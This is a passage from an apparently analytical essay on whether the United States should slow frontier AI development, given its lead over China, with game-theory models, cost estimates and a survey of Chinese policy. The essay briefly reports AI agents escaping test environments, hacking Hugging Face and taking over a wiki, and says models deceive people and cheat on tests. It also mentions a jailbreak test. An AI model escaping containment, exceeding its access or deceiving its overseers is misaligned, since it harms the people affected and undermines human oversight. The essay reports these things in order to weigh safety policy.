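| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Knowing how capable the teams are tends to make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close also knows a small cut in safety could decide the race. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

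American and Chinese developers know a lot about each other from test scores and published weights, but nobody knows how far either country is from an AI that would decide the competition. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this uncertainty left AI researchers effectively ignorant of their own capability.

The model also assumes that there is one winner, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows development. It is of little use for understanding a contest in which the lead changes several times or some safety work also improves the product.

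There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. Each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

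The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk or a player's own attitude to risk changed behaviour, and found no significant effect of either. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of being ahead or behind was only just significant, and only in some versions of the analysis. In the game, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

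### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The teams in Armstrong's model cannot choose to stay out of the race. Two simpler games include that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. People who say the United States cannot hold back usually have this game in mind. The other game is the stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. In it, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race.

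A philosophy teacher's blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how the chance of losing control of the AI turns one game into the other. In an example with invented numbers, winning is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and an uncontrolled AI is worth −90 to both. If neither builds the AI, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

With a 2% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, the average payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

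| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −11.6, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, −11.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (a payoff of 8 rather than 0) or races (−1.8 rather than −11.6). China faces the same choice, so both race and get −1.8 each, although each would get 0 if neither raced.

With a 20% chance of losing control, the game is a stag hunt:

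| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now the United States would rather hold back if China does, because even a race it was sure to win would leave it worse off on average. But it would still race if it expected China to race. The game changes when the chance of losing control passes

q = W / (W + D),

where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from an uncontrolled AI. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, q is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, q is 1%.

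The harm of losing to China does not appear in this formula, so however large, it cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a greater harm does mean the two countries have to trust each other more. With the numbers in the second table, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10, that threshold would rise to 71%.

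In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) conclude from this kind of calculation that each country needs to be fairly confident, but not certain, that the other is keeping an agreement. Inspections can therefore be useful even if they sometimes miss a violation.

A RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closer to the choice between pacing and full speed. In their model, neither country stops. Each develops AI at a baseline speed or accelerates by neglecting risks, and acceleration by either one imposes a shared cost c on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

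(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where A is the value of reaching AGI first, B is the value of reaching it second, and x is the careful country's chance of winning against one that accelerates. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the left side is 18. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is 10, but mutual caution is stable if it is 25.

In a version with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that caution is easier to sustain when AGI is probably still far off and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. If they are right, agreements will be harder to keep as AGI gets closer.

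The choice of game therefore depends largely on whether people think they could control a very powerful AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) finds the same split among experts. Those who expect the first country with superintelligent AI to dominate the others assume that it could control the system, while those who fear human extinction assume that it could not. So two people can agree about China's intentions and still disagree about whether to race.

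There are good objections to modeling the real race as a stag hunt. A reader of the blog post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligent AI to prevent their death from old age might value winning very highly, which would raise q. The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If China's leaders thought the chance of losing control was 2% while American leaders thought it was 20%, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then do better to race too.

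Both tables also use a fixed chance of disaster, but Amodei argues that the chance depends on how carefully developers train, test and examine their models. If he is right, the governments have a third option besides racing and stopping, which is to spend more on making the AI controllable.

### How fear of losing could lead to war

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: it might lose the race, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether, in which case it would not matter which country had been ahead.

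Those who expect a race to raise the risk of war give several reasons. A race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Governments also cannot count AI the way they count missiles, so both sides might go into a war expecting to win.

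The greatest danger may come from the fear that a rival is about to take a large lead. Nuclear deterrence relies on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If one country's AI could find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop nearly all of its missiles, the other could no longer be sure of striking back. Fearing this, the weaker country might use cyberattacks or bomb data centres before the stronger one finished its AI project.

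Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American project that tries to race ahead. China can steal the results and keep up if the project's security is poor, but if the security is good, China can't catch up by spying and has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely such an attack is. Politicians may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

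Experts on international security disagree about whether a close race makes AI more dangerous. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable, while Miles Brundage thinks that unrestrained competition invites disaster. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent AI. If leaders believed him, they would have less reason to strike first.

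Their third danger, losing control, depends partly on how much time and money go to safety research, and a race reduces both. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and discourages the two countries from working together on safety. Developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who favor racing because they think a few months' lead could become permanent have more reason than others to worry about losing control of AI. An AI that could defeat every army would do the most damage if it escaped control. And an AI whose lead was too big for anyone to catch up with would probably have improved very fast, leaving researchers little time to learn how to control it.

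Rendall and colleagues also suggest that the United States could reduce the danger without a treaty by sharing methods for controlling AI with its rival, because no country gains if its rival loses control. During the Cold War, it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Some methods for controlling AI might also make a rival's AI more useful, though, so sharing them could shorten the US lead.

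### Would a clear lead leave room for caution?

Supporters of a large American lead agree that a close race is dangerous. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It thinks a clear lead would relieve this pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do extra safety work.

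Armstrong's formula supports them, since a bigger lead makes the winner safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also supports them, using a newer model. In that model, each country either pauses or races, and a country that races has a 15% chance of causing disaster if it wins. When two bitter rivals are level, and a disaster would be one and a half times as bad for them as a safe victory would be good, the formulas predict that both race, so the chance of disaster is 15%. If one of them would instead win nine times out of ten at equal effort, it pauses, even though the other races. The country that is behind then wins about a third of the time, so the chance of disaster falls to about 5%.

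But the leader's caution lowers its own chance of winning from 90% to 67%, which an American president might not accept. Roussel and colleagues include members of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, though this result also helps the case for an American lead.

One problem with relying on a lead is that the United States may have to make China more hostile to get it. In Armstrong's formula, if export controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4. These numbers are invented, but the same policy can raise safety by widening the lead and lower it by increasing enmity.

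Rendall and colleagues add that a lead helps only if the country that holds it uses it to make AI safer. They doubt that the Trump administration would, given how little concern it has shown about controlling superintelligent AI. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes too easily that China would let the United States gain a monopoly on superintelligence without attacking. This last objection is weaker against a one-year lead in ordinary AI models, which would threaten China less than such a monopoly.

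### Which rivals worry the laboratories?

Several laboratories have made their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its decision to adopt the measures in its safety framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

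Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a 2023 promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that making such commitments alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic calls its safety policy a voluntary framework, and it published three further versions between late April and early July.

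Google DeepMind and OpenAI only reserved the right to do less, while Anthropic withdrew a commitment. This is good evidence that competition affects what laboratories promise, but it does not show how much less safe their models became. Companies may also blame a rival for a change they wanted anyway.

None of these statements singled out China. American rivals are also much closer than Chinese ones. OpenAI roughly matched the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in about six weeks, while China's Z.ai took about six months. In Armstrong's model, Anthropic's lead is the six weeks between it and the next team, and keeping chips from China would not have lengthened it.

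AI companies sometimes hold back releases despite competition. Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had the best public model at the time, so the pause fits the idea that leaders have room to be careful. But a company can pause releases and keep developing better models privately, so the announcement does not show that Anthropic slowed its research.

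Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost but still thinks its safety culture is inadequate. He points out that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. A promise to be at least as careful as one's rivals has the same weakness, because the rivals may all be careless.

Chinese competition may matter more to the government than to the laboratories. American politicians cite China when they reject safety laws, and without such laws each company has to worry that its American rivals will be less careful. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but much less easily between countries. If a federal law held OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the same safety standard, none of them would fall behind the others by meeting it. The nearest competitor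 outside the law would then be Chinese, and it would be three to eight months behind, whereas the American companies are within a few weeks of each other.

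## How much of the American lead would slowing down cost?

Testing and reporting rules would probably shorten the American lead by a few days. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the pacing measures Dario Amodei proposed in autumn 2026 would shorten it by between a few days and five months. Most estimates put the lead at three to eight months, so the strictest of these measures could eliminate it, but only if Chinese developers kept up their present speed even without newer American models to copy.

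### Testing, reporting and audits

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the lightest rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it could.

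Two non-profit groups, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, on budgets that Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. If a frontier training run costs at least $25 billion, as he expected, the tests would add at most 0.1% to its cost. People at AI companies told him that paperwork, staff time and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for rules requiring outside audits and chips that report their location, which he thinks campaigners will ask for next.

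Compute for frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, so a developer that loses 2% of its compute falls about five days behind. The rules would have to use up about 11% of the budget to set a developer back a month. That is nearly $3 billion on a $25 billion run, or more than a hundred times what Alexander allows for testing.

His 1% comes from informal conversations, and he considers the case where the true figure is ten times higher and there are ten such rules. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would multiply costs by 2.6, equivalent to a delay of about eight months. So opponents of regulation can reasonably worry about the total even if no single rule is expensive. But SB 53 is already law, and Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Any delay from the law must have been small compared with whatever caused that acceleration.

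Alexander thinks rules for the users of AI could do more harm. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires institutions that use AI in decisions to check every year whether it discriminates and to let the people affected appeal. A school or small business might respond by not using AI at all. That would slow everyday adoption, where he thinks China has its best chance of winning, though it would not shorten the American lead in models.

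### What Amodei proposed

Amodei called for a slower pace after a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki, as Parrack recounts. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents.

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to deceive people and cheat on tests, so researchers could use extra time to find out why they do it.

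In his September essay, he proposes three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that its employees have. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working in their offices in a similar role. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with China. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators. The evaluators need not slow research much, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it had slowed down.

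In November Amodei outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay, in an extract reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

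### How much delay the waits would cause

Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that if a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise. It would become able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland gives these figures as the middle of a wide range of outcomes.

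A wait costs less than its full length because researchers can keep working with the old model. If a new model would make research a times as fast, then a wait of w days costs

days lost = w × (1 − 1/a).

If each new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 60-day wait loses 20 days, because researchers with the old model do in 60 days what they would have done in 40 with the new one. Over six generations of models, the loss would be 120 days, which is within Lifland's range. A wait loses the most time when a new model speeds up research a lot, which is also when Amodei most wants time to examine it.

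Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits. Over six generations, 14-day waits would then add 84 days. Waits of 90 days would add 540 days, or about 18 months, which is far more than the American lead.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in training will hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

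Even a real delay at Anthropic would not shorten the American lead by the same amount, because the lead depends on the best American model, whichever company builds it. If OpenAI released a better model during those six weeks, Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI, but the American lead might not shrink.

### Can a larger stock of chips pay for a slower pace?

Parrack argues that the United States can slow its research without giving up its real advantage, which is several years' worth of compute rather than a few months' lead in models. In this version of pacing, laboratories would cap the compute they use for research but sell AI to customers as before.

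Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage over a Chinese one makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. That is close to a square-root rule:

research speed ≈ √(relative compute).

By this rule, an American laboratory could match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute. If it instead used twice as much compute as the rival, it would do research about 40% faster and have 43% of its compute left for safety and security work.

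With nine times China's total compute, the United States could also run far more AI even if the two countries' models were equally good. Suppose China had 1 unit of compute and put half of it into research, and the United States matched that amount. China would have 0.5 units left to run AI for its economy and armed forces, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack uses this comparison to argue that the United States could field several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker. If four American laboratories each used as much compute for research as all of China, the ratio of remaining compute would still be 14 to 1.

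Parrack also doubts that working at full speed always produces the fastest progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and more careful work might have avoided them. This is plausible for a single company, but other American laboratories kept going during OpenAI's delays, so the national lead may not have shrunk by as much.

Parrack's case faces three objections: China might pool its compute when American companies could not, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

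China could remove much of the American advantage by pooling all its chips in one project. An American laboratory with a fifth of American compute would then have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project and would do research about 1.3 times as fast. A laboratory with less than a ninth would be slower than the Chinese project. Pooling would be a large sacrifice for China, because it would leave no chips for its businesses or government services. American companies might want to pool their own compute in response, but Amodei says some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

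A failure of export controls would be more serious. If the national advantage fell from ninefold to twofold and the laboratories' advantage shrank in proportion, a leading American laboratory would have about 20% less compute than its Chinese rival and could not slow down without falling behind. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each chip and its equipment uses 1.5 kilowatts. However, developing AI at full speed would not protect the United States from such a failure either. China would also need time to install the chips, which would give American companies some chance to speed up again.

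The controls may also need to stay effective for only a few more years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the decisive period of AI progress will come in 2027 and 2028, when China's leading chipmaker will still be catching up.

The United States could lose its lead by accident, because nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. A government that thought it had eight months when it had three would slow down too much. To reduce that risk, it could leave a margin for error and let laboratories return to full speed if a Chinese model did unexpectedly well. If American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, American companies could make up two lost months in a little over two months. Chris Brose of Anduril, whom Thiessen quotes, fears that the United States could never recover a lost lead, but China would find it hard to pull away with so few chips.

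### How long would an eight-month lead last at half speed?

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and decide to work at half speed, while a Chinese rival keeps up the pace that both countries have had until now. Each month, the rival makes a month's progress and the Americans make half a month's, so the lead shrinks by half a month. It lasts 16 months. If v is the leader's new speed as a share of the old one, and L is the lead in months, the lead lasts

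T = L / (1 − v).

At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 32 months, and with a complete halt it lasts eight. In both cases, the Americans end up eight months behind where they would have been at full speed. An eight-month lead over an independent rival therefore allows eight months of delay in total, and the choice of speed only determines how long a period that delay is spread over.

A rival that can only copy American models won't catch up if the Americans slow down. If it takes eight months to copy each model, it stays eight months behind however fast the Americans go. When they slow to half speed, it has fewer new models to copy and eventually slows to half speed too. The gap in ability does shrink, because eight months then bring only half as much progress.

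China is somewhere in between. If c is the share of its progress that depends on copying, the lead lasts

T = L / ((1 − v)(1 − c)).

The table shows the result for an eight-month lead and a leader at half speed. It leaves out the first few months, when the follower could still copy models the leader had already released.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on copying | Follower's new speed | Time until the lead is gone |
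|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16 months |
| A quarter | 88% | 21 months |
| Half | 75% | 32 months |
| Three quarters | 63% | 64 months |
| All | 50% | Never |

Parrack's estimate of research speed roughly indicates which row applies. If American laboratories do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, China's own research accounts for only about 53% of the American pace. But the Chinese lag has stayed fairly steady, so something else has to supply the other 47%, such as distillation, published American research or departing employees. If that contribution slowed along with American research, an eight-month lead would last about 30 months at half speed. The lead would run out sooner if more efficient methods or uncounted chips explain part of the 47%.

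*America First* uses this reasoning to suggest that the United States might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. It calls the idea speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models can publicly do. It adds that American companies could slow only their public releases and keep improving their models in private. That would leave distillers less to copy and preserve the lead, but it would do nothing about the dangers of self-improvement inside the laboratories.

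### Would a follower catch up and then pass?

A critic of the copying argument could say that Chinese developers would use American models to catch up and then overtake a slow leader with their own ideas. They are clearly capable of original work. *America First* credits them with several techniques that American laboratories have since adopted.

But once a follower has caught up, it has no better model to copy and has to rely on its own research. On Parrack's figures, it would then move at 53% of full American speed. With American companies at half speed, it would pull ahead by only about ten days a year, but by 3.6 months a year if its own research could reach 80% of full American speed. So the objection is strong only if Chinese researchers can make up for their shortage of chips with better methods. In either case, American companies could go back to full speed and copy the Chinese models.

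### Security and export controls as alternatives to speed

If rivals copy quickly, working faster adds little to the American lead. American companies that worked 10% faster for a year would gain 1.2 months on an independent rival, 0.6 months on one that got half its progress from copying, and nothing on one that only copied. If better security made that last rival take eleven months to copy instead of eight, the lead would grow by three months without any faster research.

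Theft of the model weights could eliminate the whole lead at once. With a 25% chance of such a theft, an eight-month lead shrinks to six months on average. Anthropic's six-week delay would therefore be worthwhile, even for someone who cared only about the lead, if the added security lowered the chance of theft by about 17 percentage points. If the delay really shortens the lead by three days, as estimated in Lifland's model, a reduction of about one percentage point would be enough.

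Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules might lengthen the American lead by making it harder for China to get American models and chips. California's SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and a chip that reveals its location is harder to smuggle.

Export controls matter much more than either. Alexander estimates that unrestricted chip sales could reduce the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the conversion that gave five days for safety rules, this would shorten the lead by more than 13 months. Yet he says the bureau that polices smuggling had only about $50 million a year for its work on chips. He accuses some opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, of inconsistency because they also want to loosen chip controls. They can reply that sales keep China dependent on American technology, but they would have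 to show that this is worth losing many months of lead.

Amodei's answer to worries about China relies on the same comparison. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three export-control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These measures would also help a country that stayed at full speed, so they show that the United States has room to slow down, not that it should.

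### A gift to China, or far too little?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight model that everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Leavy points out that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded. The rule could therefore reduce American influence abroad even if the best American models stayed just as far ahead.

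The claim about superintelligence depends on how long the delay is. Anthropic's 14-day wait would shorten the lead by at most about a month, even if every American company adopted it. The proposed 60 to 90-day wait would leave part of an eight-month lead, but could eliminate a three-month lead if China copied nothing. Leavy's warning about the law is therefore reasonable if the lowest estimates of the lead are right, but it exaggerates the effect of what Anthropic has done so far.

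People who roughly agree on the size of the lead draw different lessons from it. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at six to nine months and wants Americans to settle their fears about AI so they can pull ahead. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, puts it at about six months but warns against staying ahead at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

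Häggström has the opposite complaint from Leavy. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85. He wants Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Amodei by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if a less careful company does. On those odds, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. This defence works only if Anthropic is that much safer than its rivals.

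Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, but he puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If nothing else changed, a one-year delay would use up a 12-month lead, and a two-year delay would put China 18 months ahead if the United States had started with a six-month lead. His plan therefore needs tighter export controls, less copying or some Chinese restraint to make up the difference. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), the foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands also argues that a slower United States would have to make a serious effort to secure restraint from China.

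Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, because even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. That makes the gap between the American lead and the necessary slowdown much bigger. Lifland does not say how many years, but if the slowdown lasted five, for example, and Washington widened the lead to 24 months, the most that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, China would still have to accept three years of delay to stay behind.

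## Would China slow down too?

China would probably reject any slowdown designed to keep it behind the United States. Nobody knows how China would respond to an offer of equal limits, because the two governments have so far agreed only to talk about AI risks. Premise 4 of the competition argument, that China would not slow down in return, depends on what Chinese leaders want from AI and on whether inspectors could check that China was complying.

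### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of a race to superintelligence between the US and China comes largely from Americans. They describe a contest whose winner will dominate the world, while the Chinese government mostly wants AI for industry, public services and economic growth. If he is right, American politicians are rushing to beat a Chinese project that does not exist, which could persuade Beijing to start one.

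He disputes the claim about China more than the idea of superintelligence. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI may at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed several experts who partly agree with him. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, which is the idea behind the AI+ Initiative. Sheehan also said that Americans fit every safety incident and mathematical breakthrough into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders look at the same events without that conclusion in mind.

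Many Chinese researchers also tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually from robots that learn in the physical world, rather than from software that rapidly improves itself, finds Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. She suspects that each country's expectations reflect what it already has, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips. If so, Chinese expectations could change once China has more chips.

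Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips further supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. If Beijing thought the next few months would decide the course of the century, it would have bought every chip it could. In November 2026, Scott Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

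Some evidence suggests that China would not slow down. Its 2017 plan calls for world leadership in AI by 2030, and the state spends heavily on AI and chips. Sheehan says Chinese leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology. But a country can want to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence, and Chinese companies still spend far less on AI than American ones.

The heads of Chinese laboratories are more explicit. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot states the same goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main goal. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Z.ai hopes its next model will train itself completely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea".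 The same post suggests that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet the superintelligence that might follow it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025, before most of this evidence appeared. His description still fits the Chinese government fairly well, but it no longer fits the laboratories. Without an agreement, the laboratories' ambitions matter more, because they will keep releasing better models regardless of the government's views on superintelligence. The government's aims matter more to whether an agreement is possible. It has already stopped companies from buying American chips and forced Alibaba and Tencent to submit to its authority, so it could probably make the laboratories slow down if it wanted to.

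Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They think they can benefit from the work American companies are doing on the hard problems of alignment and security. Developers who think this way have little reason to slow down for their own safety research, though they might adopt methods that Americans publish.

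### What Chinese law requires

China regulates AI more heavily than the competition argument usually implies. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot or other generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and hidden information in the file.

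A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, explains how to do the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, and the first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Discrimination, trade secrets and privacy come later.

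These rules show that Beijing will make its companies do extra work before a release, even while competing with the United States. They are much weaker evidence that it would limit frontier development, because they exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public. A laboratory could use a new model to build the next one without registering anything. The tests also mostly concern what a chatbot tells people, rather than whether it could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. A government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

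Few Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 but published detailed safety tests only that September, with its paper in *Nature*. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on safety. It gave failing grades to the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. The grades partly measure openness, so a laboratory that tests carefully but publishes nothing scores badly.

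In 2025, CAISI tested models' safeguards with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round them. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI may have a conflict of interest, because its parent department also runs the export controls against China, but DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so others could repeat the test.

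In a sign of more caution, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's hacking score. Removing the material suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because users can train refusals away fairly easily but have to find or recreate missing knowledge themselves.

### China's answers to the calls for a slowdown

Chinese officials rejected Dario Amodei's September proposal within two days. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The headline of Stan's report describes this as accusing Amodei of following a Cold War script. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

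Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, objected more specifically that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and openly hopes to widen the American lead, even though he accepts that a slower pace would eventually require China's cooperation. That is a fair description of the plan, and few governments would help a rival stay ahead of them. The rejection is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

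Some Chinese experts object to slowing down on any terms. On 30 November, Amodei and Sam Altman published essays about the pace of AI, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". Two days later, Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "because of one concern or another". Gao runs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

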